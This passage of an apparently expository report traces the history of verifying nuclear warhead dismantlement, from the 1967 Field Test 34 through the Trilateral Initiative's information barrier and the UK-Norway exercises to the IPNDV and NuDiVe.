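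The organisers designed four types of fake, most of them meant to fail at a particular level of access. The first was a hollow practice bomb containing a ball of plutonium packed in foam, which inspectors should have spotted once they could look through an access door. The second was an artillery shell loaded with the wrong uranium, which a gamma-ray detector should have exposed. Inspectors needed an X-ray to detect the third, a training bomb with a cylinder of uranium-235 bolted inside. The organisers expected the fourth, a mock warhead in the body of a Hawk anti-aircraft missile, to pass every check.

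Each level of access included everything from the levels before it. The numbers of classified items cover the whole exercise, including plant tours and laboratory work:

| Level | What inspectors could newly do | Fakes detected | All calls correct | Classified items exposed | Experts' score for the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Examine, measure and weigh the outside | 3% | 48% | 34 | 8.6 |
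| A2 | Look through access doors, use Geiger counters | 40% | 68% | 41 | 18.1 |
| A3 | Take photographs, use neutron counters and gamma spectrometers | 53% | 75% | 60 | 27.4 |
| A4 | Study X-ray plates | 62% | 80% | 112 | 97.2 |
| A5 | Follow the full disassembly (paper exercise only) | 100% | 100% | not counted | 445.2 |

Inspectors had to call an object real unless they could give a reason for doubting it, so they usually judged real weapons correctly at every level of access. Ten of the 18 objects in each batch were real, so calling every object real would have scored 56%. The teams at A1, who had only an outside view, did worse than that because they sometimes rejected real weapons and caught almost no fakes. Even with X-rays, no team judged a whole batch correctly.

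These rates depend heavily on which fakes the organisers chose. The organisers had planned for inspectors to catch none at A1 and a quarter, a half and three quarters at the next three levels, and the results were close to that. A host trying to cheat would have no reason to include fakes that were easy to detect.

After the trial, anonymous experts scored how much the information from each level would be worth to a foreign country. The table averages their scores for the Soviet Union and for a country without nuclear weapons, such as Sweden. From A1 to A3, the share of correct calls rose by 27 percentage points and the score rose by about 19. Adding X-rays increased accuracy by only 5 more percentage points but more than tripled the score. Full access to the disassembly gave perfect identification, and its score was over four times the X-ray score, although a few extremely high scores raised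 that average.

Radiation detectors seem to offer the best trade-off on these figures, but the U.S. Atomic Energy Commission's staff warned in a memorandum written a month after the fieldwork, *Project Cloud Gap* (1967), that even a portable Geiger counter had revealed extremely sensitive design information, especially for some of the thermonuclear weapons. The experts' scores measured usefulness to a foreign country, which may explain part of the difference, but officials who had to approve an inspection would probably have listened to the Commission.

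Much of the leakage came from the plants. Inspectors worked out the size of a weapon's plutonium core, or pit, from empty shipping containers that were unclassified on their own. The length of an antenna on one casing revealed the frequency of the weapon's radar fuze. One team learned another secret by analyzing a speck of radioactive material from a work area that staff had already cleaned. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency estimated that a purpose-built plant, with masked weapons and blended uranium, would cut the number of exposed items at A1 from 34 to one. But inspectors could barely detect fakes at A1, and a new plant would not help them detect more.

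### Checking the uranium

The offer to the Soviet Union concerned quantities of material, so the inspectors also had to confirm how much plutonium and uranium was recovered. They did much worse at this than at spotting fake weapons. The plants' laboratory staff tampered with 187 of 504 measurements, for instance by adjusting a mass spectrometer from another location. The inspectors caught seven cases, mostly because equipment failed or someone made a mistake. Once, a technician mentioned in front of them that an instrument part had been changed overnight. Three professional scientists from the company that ran the Tennessee plant then repeated the exercise and detected no tampering.

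Specialists who reviewed the results thought that a host in control of the laboratory could overstate the uranium-235 in a sample by up to 5%. On a transfer of 60,000 kilograms, a 5% overstatement would hide a shortfall of nearly 2,900 kilograms. The inspectors could not rely on weighing instead, because their total weights for a batch before and after destruction differed by as much as 800 pounds. That was about 3% of the batch's weight, but nearly as much as the weight of all the nuclear material in it. The agency recommended that inspectors analyse samples only in a laboratory they fully controlled.

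The Commission's staff had thought from the start that the trial was "of doubtful value". They believed that nobody could be sure a weapon was real without detonating it. Government officials had already decided that it did not matter whether the weapons were real, as long as the agreed amount of material reached peaceful uses. If only the amount of material mattered, the laboratory results were more important than the detection of fakes, but the laboratory was where a cheating host was least likely to be caught. The Soviet Union had repeatedly rejected the American proposals, and no agreement put the procedures to use.

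### Warheads return to the agenda

The treaties of the following two decades counted missiles and bombers. American scientists measured a warhead aboard a Soviet cruiser in the Black Sea in 1989, but negotiators took up warhead destruction again only after the Cold War, when both countries were dismantling weapons in large numbers. In March 1997, Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin agreed in Helsinki on the outline of a START III treaty, which would include measures to make stocks of strategic warheads more transparent and to provide for their destruction. They planned to start negotiating once START II, signed in 1993, had entered into force. It never did, because ratification problems delayed it until it was abandoned in 2002, as Mayhew and colleagues recount.

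In a 1997 analysis of dismantlement options, the US Energy Department, which owns Pantex, studied what Russian inspectors might be allowed to do there. The options ranged from checking declarations to following individual warheads through the plant. The department faced the same tradeoff between confidence in verification and secrecy that Field Test 34 had measured.

American and Russian weapons laboratories also worked together directly on instruments, without waiting for a treaty. One instrument, the Nuclear Materials Identification System developed at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, sends neutrons from a californium source into an object and records how the radiation that comes out is correlated in time. The resulting signature can reveal a difference of about 4% in the amount of nuclear material, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). Two of the ten systems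 in existence were at Russian weapons laboratories, and scientists at the laboratory in Sarov used theirs to work out the mass and thickness of plutonium shells.

A signature that precise is well suited to template measurement. But some template methods require the parties to store classified data, so American programmes developed them less (Kouzes and Geelhood, 2002, *Composite Signatures of Nuclear and Non-Nuclear Technologies*). The laboratories concentrated instead on attribute measurement, mainly for a storage facility that the United States was helping to build at Mayak in Russia to hold plutonium and uranium from dismantled weapons.

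### The Trilateral Initiative

The United States, Russia and the IAEA launched the Trilateral Initiative in September 1996. The IAEA was to verify some of the nuclear material that the two countries' weapons programmes did not need, so that other governments would have evidence that it was not going back into weapons. Some of this material still had classified properties, such as the shape or composition of a weapon component. Ordinary IAEA equipment would have revealed those properties to the inspectors, many of whom come from states without nuclear weapons.

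The leaders of the three organisations, known as the principals, supervised a joint working group. Lawyers from the three parties drafted a Model Verification Agreement, which each country could use to conclude its own agreement with the Agency. A state that concluded such an agreement would place specified material under inspection and commit not to return it to weapons. A team of technical experts worked on the measuring equipment from December 1997.

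That team described its results in Langner, Hsue and colleagues (2001), in *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium*, a joint paper by American, Russian and IAEA specialists. They had agreed on three attributes for a container:

- It holds plutonium.
- The ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 is less than 0.1. Plutonium made for weapons has little of the heavier isotope.
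- The mass of plutonium is above an agreed threshold.

After four years of meetings the threshold was still blank. The experts expected it to vary from one stock of material to another.

A container that passed all three tests would hold a certain amount of plutonium suitable for weapons. The tests could not establish that the plutonium had come from a warhead. The initiative dealt with the last stage of the process, after a country had decided it no longer needed the material, and did not cover dismantlement.

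### From radiation to a green light

The experts specified a system that combined two standard instruments, a gamma-ray spectrometer and a neutron counter, and surrounded them with an information barrier. A measurement would go roughly as follows, with gamma-ray energies taken from Johnson's *Attributes and Thresholds in Measurements for Transparency Initiatives* (2000), which describes a closely related system at Los Alamos, the weapons laboratory in New Mexico.

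1. Check the instruments. The operator calibrates the gamma-ray detector, measures the background radiation, and tests the neutron counter with a small californium source.
2. Measure something that isn't secret. In "open mode", inspectors can connect a monitor or printer, see all the data for an unclassified piece of plutonium, and judge whether the system works.
3. Switch to "secure mode". The host places the container in a shielded chamber. No monitor or printer can now be attached, and the operator's only controls are a few simple switches.
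4. Count the gamma rays. Peaks at energies near 345, 645 and 658 kiloelectronvolts show that plutonium is present. The relative sizes of peaks between 630 and 670 give the isotope ratio. The software ignores the rest of the spectrum, which leaves less secret data to leak.
5. Count the neutrons. Plutonium-240 atoms often split spontaneously and release several neutrons at almost the same moment. By recording how often neutrons arrive in groups, the counter can estimate how much plutonium-240 there is.
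6. Calculate the mass. Suppose that the counter finds 30 grams of plutonium-240 and the isotope ratio is 0.06. The container then holds 30 ÷ 0.06 = 500 grams of plutonium-239, and about 530 grams altogether.
7. Compare each result with its threshold. The computer reduces every attribute to a yes or a no and sends it through a one-way data barrier to the display, where a green light means yes and a red light means no.
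8. Erase the data. The computer has no hard drive and keeps measurements only in memory that empties when the power goes off. If anyone opens the system during a secret measurement, a separate circuit, the security watchdog, cuts the power at once.

Calculating the plutonium mass requires both measurements, because a small amount of plutonium rich in plutonium-240 can produce the same neutron count as a larger amount with little of it. The designers wanted the system to take both at the same time so that secret data would stay in memory as briefly as possible.

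Langner and colleagues kept the security circuits separate from the detectors and computers, so the measuring equipment receives no signal about which mode the system is in. It should therefore behave the same way with a secret object as with the plutonium that the inspector has just watched it measure. This gives the inspector some reason to trust the green light, but the inspector would still have to check the hardware for a hidden switch.

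Reference samples were another difficulty. IAEA inspectors usually calibrate an instrument with a sample from the stock they are checking, after verifying the sample independently. Here they could not verify a sample without learning classified information, so they had to calibrate with unclassified plutonium that might be very different from the plutonium in storage.

### Los Alamos, August 2000

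American laboratories built two prototypes. They demonstrated one at a Trilateral Initiative workshop at Los Alamos in June 1999 and showed the other to a Russian delegation there on 16 August 2000. That prototype was formally outside the initiative but involved many of the same experts. It tested six attributes, including the initiative's three.

The delegation first watched the system measure two unclassified objects in open mode. One was a set of five plates of plutonium-aluminium alloy from an old reactor experiment, about 25 grams each, arranged in the shape of a dumbbell. The other was 1.5 kilograms of plutonium oxide powder. Johnson, in *Sources and Thresholds for the United States Demonstration*, described both objects and the thresholds, from which one can work out the lights that they should have produced:

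| Attribute | Condition for a green light | Plates | Oxide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium present | Gamma-ray peaks clear of the background by five standard deviations | Green | Green |
| Isotope ratio | Plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 below 0.1 | Red | Green |
| Mass | 500 grams of plutonium | Red | Green |
| Age | Separated from americium before 1 January 1997 | Green | Probably green |
| Absence of oxide | At least one of two signs of oxide missing | Green | Red |
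| Symmetry | None of eight groups of detectors more than 15% from the average | Red | Usually green |

The plates contained about 12% plutonium-240. If nearly all the rest was plutonium-239, the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 was 12 ÷ 88, or about 0.14. This was over the limit, although random variation in the counts would have let the plates pass about 2% of the time. The five plates weighed 25 grams each, or 125 grams in total, which was far too little. The dumbbell shape failed the symmetry test.

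The oxide test was more complicated, because no radiation measurement can prove directly that plutonium is a metal. The system checked for two signs of oxide, extra single neutrons and a gamma-ray peak at 871 kiloelectronvolts associated with oxygen, and showed a red light only if it detected both. The aluminium in the plates produced extra neutrons but no oxygen peak, so the plates passed. Researchers preparing the demonstration found that nitrogen could produce the peak too, so it was also an imperfect indicator.

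For the oxide powder, the ratio was about 6 ÷ 94, or 0.06. The powder contained roughly 1.3 kilograms of plutonium, well above the threshold, so only the oxide light should have been red.

The operators then switched to secure mode and measured a real weapon pit. *The Fissile Material Transparency Technology Demonstration* reports that the system confirmed the pit had the declared characteristics of weapons-grade plutonium and released no classified information. The Russians chose to have the oxide measured again in secure mode, to compare the lights with the open result. Finally, the Americans showed that an attempt to breach the barrier would shut the system down.

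The visitors could see most of the lights turn both red and green, but not those for age or the presence of plutonium. The Americans had a recently processed oxide sample that would have failed the age test, but left it out for lack of time. They also did not try to fool the system with a fake. The demonstration showed that the equipment could measure a pit without exposing its secrets, but provided much less evidence about how well the system would detect cheating.

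Some of the thresholds would have made cheating easier. The mass limit came from an unclassified statement that every American pit containing plutonium has at least 500 grams of it. If a pit held more, a host could keep the excess, present the rest and still get a green light. Johnson explains that the isotope limit of 0.1 also had a diplomatic purpose. Russia treated its own definition of weapons-grade plutonium as sensitive, so the Americans chose a number that was not based on it. That number was well away from both the American weapons-grade range and the value of about 0.25 for plutonium from power reactors. With short counting times, a measured ratio could be off by about 10%, and a limit closer to real weapons-grade material would sometimes have rejected genuine items.

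The designers also dropped a seventh attribute, gallium, which manufacturers add to plutonium metal to stabilise it. Their detectors could not reliably find gallium even in samples known to contain it.

### Why nobody used the system

By late 2001, the experts had provisionally agreed on the specifications, and the parties were preparing contracts for a Russian-built prototype that might eventually go to Mayak. The United States was planning a separate system for Mayak. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Technical Statement of Work for the Four-Attribute Measurement System with Information Barrier* (2001) set out the requirements for that system.

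The prototypes sometimes developed faults that appeared only in secure mode, when the barrier blocked all diagnostic information, and engineers spent a lot of time hunting for the causes. Langner and colleagues suggested a private display on which the host could read error codes. Because this would give the host a view into the system that the inspector lacked, they proposed another one-way barrier to prevent tampering through the display. They also worried about keeping inspectors confident in the results across a very large stock of containers, and suggested simpler detectors to check that each container stayed in its place.

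The initiative ended in September 2002, when the three parties announced that the working group had completed its task. Neither the United States nor Russia concluded an agreement with the IAEA based on the model text, so the Agency never verified any material under it.

In 2001, the Trilateral Initiative's technical team still saw the central difficulty as convincing an inspector that a closed system was working properly. Rockwood and Shea, who had both worked on the initiative at the IAEA, put more weight in *Nuclear Disarmament* on what it had achieved. They argue that the model agreement could still serve as the basis for agreements between the Agency and nuclear-armed states, and that governments could pick up the work where it stopped.

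The legal text was ready to sign, but the engineers still needed a mass threshold, a Russian prototype and a better way to find faults. These engineering problems don't explain very well why the initiative ended when it did. The principals reaffirmed the plan for the Russian prototype in September 2001, then closed the initiative a year later without a signed agreement. More laboratory work might have improved the instrument, but only the two governments could decide to let inspectors use it.

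## The UK–Norway Initiative and the four-country exercise that followed

By the mid-2000s most of the people who understood information barriers were government scientists in nuclear-armed states, and they had published little on the subject. A group of Norwegian institutions raised this when it reviewed three British working papers on warhead verification. The group argued that even a barrier that worked perfectly might not convince a country without nuclear weapons unless that country's own experts had helped to develop it. It also thought the British should have asked what verification needed instead of which methods they already had. VERTIC, a London nongovernmental organisation that later observed the joint research, describes the review in *Verifying Warhead Dismantlement*.

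At the 2005 NPT Review Conference, the British government expressed interest in working with other governments on verification. In late 2006, its Ministry of Defence began an exchange with VERTIC and the Norwegian Radiation Protection Authority, and research started in 2007. According to Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010), this was the first time a nuclear-armed state and a non-nuclear state had tried to collaborate in this field.

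The weapons laboratory AWE took part for the United Kingdom. Norway's participants were its radiation authority, the Institute for Energy Technology, the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment and the seismic institute NORSAR. The British Ministry of Defence and the Norwegian Foreign Ministry funded the work, according to *NWS and NNWS*, a talk by one of the Norwegian scientists (Høibråten, 2011).

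The two sides had somewhat different aims. The Norwegians hoped to learn how a country like theirs could make another country's disarmament more believable. VERTIC reports that an important aim for the British was to show non-nuclear states how complicated dismantlement is, and that they saw workable inspection procedures as a bonus.

### Keeping weapon secrets out

To stay within the NPT's ban on sharing weapon knowledge, the partners kept the project unclassified and swapped roles. Norway played Torland, a fictional kingdom with nuclear weapons, and Britain played the Republic of Luvania, a state without them that sent the inspectors. The Norwegians had no warhead secrets, so as hosts they protected whatever they thought a nuclear-armed state would want to hide.

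The first exercises took place in Norway. The planners created an imaginary weapons complex at two of the research institutes in Kjeller, according to the Norwegian radiation authority, DSA (2009). They used building blocks that any such complex might contain and avoided modelling it on a real one.

Torland had declared that it would dismantle its last ten Odin bombs, and it invited Luvania to monitor the dismantling of one. Odin was a mock bomb with a fictional yield of 30 kilotons. Cobalt-60, a radioactive metal with many civilian uses, stood in for the plutonium.

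The role swap made the exercise safe but less realistic. The "non-nuclear" inspectors came from the UK, which builds warheads, so they presumably knew much more about what to look for than Norwegian inspectors would have.

### Taking Odin apart

After a dry run in November 2008, the British team visited the site in December to see the buildings and negotiate the inspection. They asked to measure the bomb's radiation outside its container, since otherwise they couldn't be sure that the container held a bomb. The hosts refused, suspecting that the inspectors wanted a longer look at the weapon's shape. The inspectors admitted that this was partly true.

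The agreement from the visit left too many details open. The planners filled the gaps by writing minutes of a fictional meeting, but many of the British players hadn't read them when the main inspection began in June 2009.

The inspection took several days. In simplified form, it went like this:

1. Measure the container. The inspectors first saw Odin inside a transport container. The information barrier showed a green light, which meant that the radiation matched Torland's declaration.
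2. Search the room. They swept the dismantlement area with gamma and neutron detectors to check that nobody had hidden radioactive material there.
3. Seal it. They put seals on the inside of the rooms. The host supplied the seals and might have kept duplicates, so the inspectors added a dab of adhesive with glitter in it and photographed the random pattern. They later took a second photograph and flicked between the two on a computer to spot any change.
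4. Wait outside. The hosts took the nuclear assembly out of the bomb casing and later separated the pit from the explosives. The inspectors could not watch, but they checked the people and equipment going in and out.
5. Measure again. After each stage the barrier had to show a green light for the container that supposedly held the nuclear material. The inspectors checked all the other containers with ordinary detectors, and these could leave only if they were empty of radioactive material.
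6. Search the room again and follow the pit, in its sealed container, to a monitored store.

The barrier gave the expected green light all four times. The inspectors reported high confidence that the declared objects had gone through the whole process, and the hosts were satisfied that no secrets had leaked.

But neither the measurements nor the documents could show that the object was an Odin bomb. The partners called this the "initialisation problem", which is the same problem as warhead authentication. A green light for one radioactive material is weak evidence that an object is a bomb. VERTIC concluded that the inspectors could have only "some confidence" that a warhead had been dismantled, and attributed the inspectors' higher figure partly to the hosts' openness.

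### What went wrong

The hosts had so few staff that the same people had to escort the inspectors and help with the technical work. At times the inspectors outnumbered them and could take measurements unsupervised. Under the agreement, host staff were to take every measurement while inspectors watched. VERTIC reports that because of misunderstandings the inspectors took them all, and that Torland lost control of a major part of the process. "All" may be too strong, since a photograph in NORSAR's *Research into Nuclear Disarmament* (2012) shows a host representative operating the information barrier while an inspector watches.

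Some seals peeled off the painted walls, and the inspectors found it almost impossible to seal vehicles to their satisfaction. They also couldn't seal the tools that the hosts had covered to protect secrets, even though a cover might have hidden a shielded container for smuggling out the pit. The security cameras in the exercise were imaginary. When the inspectors found that someone had disturbed some seals, imaginary footage from these cameras showed that an employee who knew nothing about the exercise had pulled on a door.

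Norway and the United Kingdom acknowledged that the host could have diverted material at several points. They doubted that a host would have taken the risk, because it could not have predicted these opportunities and was unlikely to get them again. That seems right if a staff shortage is accidental, but a host planning to cheat could arrange one.

### A less helpful host

The Norwegian buildings were not high-security sites, so the partners ran a shorter exercise in December 2010 at one of AWE's sites in the United Kingdom. They surrounded a low-security building there with mock checkpoints. This time the British played Torland and the Norwegians inspected. Several of the Norwegians had experience with real inspections of chemical weapons or civilian nuclear material.

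The planners told the hosts to put security first and to respond to requests without volunteering anything. According to the Initiative's report on the exercise, *The United Kingdom - Norway Initiative: Further Research into Managed Access of Inspectors* (2012), the inspectors asked for building plans, satellite positioning readings, the dimensions of the weapon container and a chance to count all ten bombs. They received no plans, could not take position readings and learned nothing about how the container was made. The hosts explained that the container was part of the weapon's physical protection.

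Safety rules limited each visit to four inspectors and 75 minutes. The inspectors thought this meant 75 minutes in the room with the container, but the hosts started counting when the inspectors entered the building, and changing into protective clothing took up much of that time. Once inside, they had to stay on marked walkways. They left without knowing how someone might smuggle material out of the building or how it fitted into the rest of the dismantlement process.

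The inspectors had met their formal objectives but had little confidence in the results. The UK-Norway Initiative concluded that a cooperative host makes inspection easier and raises confidence. This is plausible, but the comparison with 2009 can't separate the effect of the hosts' manner from that of the information they withheld.

### What a mock bomb can test

Role-play is good at uncovering practical problems. A laboratory test of a seal would probably not have involved a painted wall in Norway, and two lawyers drafting an inspection agreement might never have noticed that they meant different things by "facility". Role-play also gives people practice at the other side's job. The partners found the November 2008 dry run indispensable, even though it only prepared them for another exercise.

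The exercises could not show how often inspectors would catch cheating, because the hosts did not try to cheat. The inspectors' "high confidence" in the 2009 exercise was therefore never tested against deception. Field Test 34, which used fakes, had at least produced a detection rate.

The substitute material made some of the work easier too. Cobalt-60 gives off two strong gamma rays, which are far easier to identify than plutonium's crowded spectrum. It gives off no neutrons, so the neutron detectors the inspectors carried through the rooms could not have found the mock pit if it had been hidden there. The secrets the Norwegians protected were invented, so no real weapon design was at risk, and a security officer guarding a real one might have refused many of the things they allowed.

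The partners themselves began to question how reliable the inspectors' confidence was. From 2013 they worked with King's College London on exercises for students. Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) reports six of these exercises, with students from universities in six countries, including Egypt, Russia and South Africa. The King's researchers distinguished confidence, a judgement based on evidence, from trust, a belief about the other side's intentions. By those definitions, the 2009 inspectors mixed the two when they listed Torland's "exemplary" cooperation among their reasons for high confidence.

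### The jointly built barrier

*Presentation on the UK–Norway Initiative on Nuclear Warhead Dismantlement Verification* (Reistad, Burjan and colleagues, 2009) sets out the three assumptions from which the partners started designing their information barrier. Both sides would trust only a device they had developed together. Complicated electronics would be hard to authenticate. Even if engineers could authenticate them, they would struggle to convince the politicians who had to rely on the result. The design therefore had to be as simple as possible.

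AWE built one prototype and the Norwegians built another from the same design. A germanium detector records the energies of the gamma rays, and a battery-powered electronic unit checks whether they match the declared material. The unit shows a green or red light, then deletes the data. Its parts are ordinary commercial components on separate modules, so that an inspector can examine them for unauthorised changes.

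The 2009 version of the barrier could recognise only cobalt-60. The engineers then adapted it for plutonium, and in autumn 2012 they tried it on samples of several hundred grams at Dounreay, a nuclear site in Scotland. Inspectors from Euratom, the European nuclear safeguards body, were present. The engineers improved the software and tested the barrier again in 2014 on standard plutonium samples. By then it could check whether the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240 was above an agreed threshold. It still did not measure mass, which the Trilateral Initiative's system had been designed to do more than a decade earlier. The barrier's designers were more interested in whether two countries could trust the same device.

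To study that question, the partners wrote two versions of the software that did the same calculation, so they could compare how hard each was to authenticate. One was in Ada, a programming language that is fairly easy to read, but a program called a compiler has to translate it for the machine, and an inspector would have to trust the compiler too. The other was in assembly code, which is much closer to what the machine runs but tedious to check.

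### Choosing copies at random

Random selection lets inspectors take apart copies of a measuring device, while the one used on a warhead can stay on site. The host makes several identical devices and can check each one for hidden memory beforehand, without knowing which one the inspector will use. The inspector then picks some to take away and dismantle, and another for the measurement.

Suppose the host supplies ten copies and has secretly rigged two. The inspector opens four at random, then uses one of the remaining six. The chance that all four opened copies are clean is one in three. If they are, two of the other six are rigged, so the chance that the inspector uses a rigged one is also one in three. The host therefore has a one-in-nine chance of getting its false reading and a two-in-three chance of being caught. Rigging only one copy, or more than two, would lower its chance of success.

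The partners tried the method on seals in the 2010 exercise. The Norwegians selected two sets and took one away to test destructively. They were supposed to keep the other in sight, in a clear plastic bag, until the hosts applied it, but both sides lost sight of the bag at some points between the selection and the sealing. An inspector can no longer rely on the arithmetic once the host has had a chance to swap the chosen copies.

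The method also assumes that an inspector who opens a rigged copy will recognise the change. This is reasonable for a plastic seal but much less so for a microchip. In the joint barrier, the host could replace any module at the inspector's request before use, and the inspector could also examine most of them afterwards, but not the one that had processed the secret data. VERTIC pointed out that the detector always measures the full spectrum, so someone could copy or alter the signal before it reaches the barrier's software. The partners had at first left the detector out of the project and concentrated on the electronics behind it.

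VERTIC still considered multiple copies the most workable solution, and argued that even a low chance of detection can deter tampering. If inspectors had a 4% chance of noticing each act of tampering, roughly the rate in Field Test 34, they would have a 56% chance of noticing at least one act in 20. But this calculation assumes 20 separate chances to notice, and a host that rigs one barrier at the factory tampers only once and can benefit every time the inspector uses it.

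In 2015 Norway and the United Kingdom still described their barrier as a research tool that would be difficult to use in a real inspection. Norwegian researchers later tested its method on spent reactor fuel (Syed, Hustveit and colleagues, 2021, *Testing And Verifying Information Barrier Methodology On Spent Fuel Assemblies*). *Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware* presents a newer design, which builds on American work and divides the device in two. A "red" side handles the secret data and passes only the result to a "black" side, where people can read it. The host supplies the red side's hardware, while its firmware (built-in software) comes separately.

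### The Quad and LETTERPRESS

In December 2011 the partners invited other governments to a workshop in London. Twelve non-nuclear states and the United States sent delegates, who broadly agreed that the technology still needed major development. Some suggested that exercises might turn out differently with people from other countries and backgrounds.

By 2015 the partners had also criticized their own work for developing equipment and procedures without deciding much about the treaty or the weapons complex around them. Inspectors kept finding that they could not judge what they needed in one building without knowing what happened in the others. The two governments planned to use more detailed scenarios and look for additional partners.

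Norway and the United Kingdom joined Sweden and the United States in the Quad Nuclear Verification Partnership, which has two members with nuclear weapons and two without. Its first project was LETTERPRESS, a role-played inspection in the field, according to *Highlights of the Quad Multilateral Nuclear Arms Control Research Initiative LETTERPRESS Simulation* (2019). It took place in 2017 at RAF Honington, a former British weapons base. Norway and the United Kingdom had not used a military base before, having held their earlier exercises at research institutes and on part of a weapons laboratory's site.

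ExchangeMonitor's *NNSA Touts Role in Multilateral Nonproliferation Program* (2017) reported that the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which runs the American weapons laboratories, called LETTERPRESS one of many exercises planned over several years. The Quad was also meant to supply ideas and experience to larger groups such as the IPNDV. The UK government's *National Report on Treaty on the Non Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, in which Britain accounts to other NPT members for its disarmament work, includes the Quad as a case study.

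## The International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification

All four members of the Quad also belong to the much larger IPNDV. In the second half of 2013, US State Department officials began considering an informal group of countries that would look for ways to verify disarmament. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nongovernmental organisation in Washington, was then working on a two-year study of the same subject. It recommended building a worldwide corps of verification experts from countries with and without nuclear weapons. The two combined their plans, and in December 2014 the State Department announced that it would lead the Partnership in cooperation with NTI, according to IPNDV's report on its first phase.

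The members first met in the United States in March 2015. By 2024 the Partnership had 30 members, including the Holy See, plus the European Union, according to Switzerland and the United States' *International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification* (2024). Of these, only France, the United Kingdom and the United States have nuclear weapons. The others include American allies such as Japan and Poland, as well as Brazil, Indonesia, Mexico and Nigeria. Russia and China attended the first phase as observers but took no part in the second, according to the Hiroshima Organization for Global Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2026* (2026). Russia and China, two of the three countries that would have to sign the treaty President Trump wants, are therefore outside the Partnership.

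Small working groups do most of the work, meeting several times a year and reporting to a plenary of senior officials and technical experts. In the first phase, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom chaired the group on verification objectives, Australia and Poland chaired the one on inspections, and Sweden and the United States chaired the one on technology. The three groups wrote more than 50 working papers in total. The published results don't bind any government, which presumably makes it easier for officials to agree on them.

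Members pay for at least some of the practical work. The German and French foreign ministries financed the largest exercise described below, and Belgium's nuclear research centre sponsored an experiment with detectors.

### The 14-step model

The Partnership's best-known product is a step-by-step model of a warhead's path from the missile or aircraft to the disposal of its parts. In its first phase, the Partnership worked out inspections only for the middle steps, 6 to 10, which members considered among the most important and technically difficult.

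| Step | What the host does | What inspectors would do |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Takes the weapon off its missile or aircraft and stores it at the base | Left for later phases |
| 3–5 | Moves it to long-term storage, keeps it there, then takes it to the dismantlement plant | Left for later phases |
| 6 | Stores it at the plant | Check seals and records, measure for nuclear material and explosives |
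| 7 | Moves it to the dismantlement room | Stay away during the move, then recheck the seals |
| 8 | Takes it apart | Search the room before and after, monitor the doors, measure the containers that come out |
| 9 | Moves the parts to storage at the plant | Stay away during the move, then recheck the seals |
| 10 | Stores the parts | Monitor the building and repeat the measurements from time to time |
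| 11–12 | Takes the parts to another site for monitored storage | Left for later phases |
| 13–14 | Takes them to a disposal plant and disposes of them | Left for later phases |

The model also assumes a declaration by the host at every step. Australia's foreign ministry (DFAT) calls the model an analytic tool in *Concepts for multilateral verification of reductions in nuclear weapons* and says that a real sequence would depend on the country's own weapons programme. The model is useful mainly because it lets people from 30 delegations discuss the same point in the process. For example, they can ask an engineer who claims that a detector works whether it works at step 6, on a whole weapon in a container, or only at step 8, on the separated material.

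In the first phase, the experts assumed that the inspected state would comply fully and cooperate, within the limits set by safety, security and secrecy. This is a reasonable way to start designing procedures. But verification exists because a state might not comply, and a procedure that works with a cooperative host may fail with one that has planned to get around it.

Most earlier verification experience came from agreements between two countries. With many parties, every host has to accept the same rules, although each plant has its own secrets and hazards. The working group on inspections proposed two layers of documents. A common protocol would set out the goals and permitted methods for everyone. Each host would then negotiate an agreement for its own plant, covering matters such as managed access. An executive body of the treaty would have to approve how that agreement carried out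 the protocol.

### What the first phase judged ready

The experts were most confident about the chain of custody. Seals, tags, cameras and door monitors already existed, and the experts thought a combination of them would be enough to show that nobody had removed a weapon or its parts unobserved. Safety and security rules would still limit which of these devices inspectors could use near a weapon.

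They were less satisfied with the measurements. Several kinds of detector can find plutonium in a closed container. Uranium is harder to detect because it gives off fewer neutrons and weaker gamma rays. Conventional explosives are harder still. The available methods had limited sensitivity and could show only that explosives might be present. The container's mass and centre of gravity might provide further clues, but a host would probably treat both as classified.

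Any measurement of the nuclear material would also need an information barrier. In 2017, the experts found the concepts promising but thought they needed more work to become a usable system. American scientists had already shown a Russian delegation a working prototype at Los Alamos in 2000.

Even with a complete set of good instruments, inspectors would have to infer what happened during dismantlement from many indirect observations, and IPNDV concluded that they could never be completely certain that no material had gone missing. The working group on objectives added that dismantling weapons leads to disarmament only if nobody is producing new weapons material, which inspectors at a dismantlement plant cannot check.

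In June 2017, members of the three groups spent a day talking through steps 6 to 10, as IPNDV's *Walkthrough Exercise Summary* describes. The Partnership then concluded that the available technologies and procedures offered a path that "should make possible" the dismantlement of warheads under multilateral monitoring. It said more work was needed on declarations, the handling of inspection data, information barriers, measurements of nuclear material and explosives, and templates. Nobody had yet tried the proposed combination of measures in practice.

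### Five practical tests

The second phase, from March 2018 to December 2019, moved on to practical work. NTI's *IPNDV Phase II Summary Report* lists five events:

- an exercise in Germany called NuDiVe, short for Nuclear Disarmament Verification, in which one team dismantled a simulated warhead and another inspected the process;
- a tabletop exercise in Utrecht on issues that run through all 14 steps;
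- a Dutch demonstration of ways to detect high explosives;
- a Belgian experiment on ways to detect the presence or absence of plutonium and highly enriched uranium;
- a Canadian demonstration of muon tomography, which uses natural particles from cosmic rays to find dense material inside a container.

The Dutch, Belgian and Canadian work addressed measurement gaps identified in the first phase. The Belgian Nuclear Research Centre organised its experiment with participants from several member countries to assess different detection methods for the same purpose. Testing for absence matters as much as testing for presence, because inspectors need it when they search the dismantlement room. A detector that recognises plutonium at close range may be little use in that search if the plutonium is hidden behind shielding in a wall.

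The second phase confirmed the earlier judgement that multilateral verification was possible but difficult. The members also concluded that they would have to adapt the tools to each country's weapons complex.

### NuDiVe

France and Germany ran NuDiVe in 2019 and again in April 2022 at a radiation laboratory in the Jülich research centre in western Germany. Both exercises focused on step 8 and tested whether inspectors could confirm that nobody had diverted nuclear material during a dismantlement they were not allowed to watch. Participants in 2019 thought the written procedures were too complicated, so the organisers added a shorter checklist for 2022. They also brought in new equipment.

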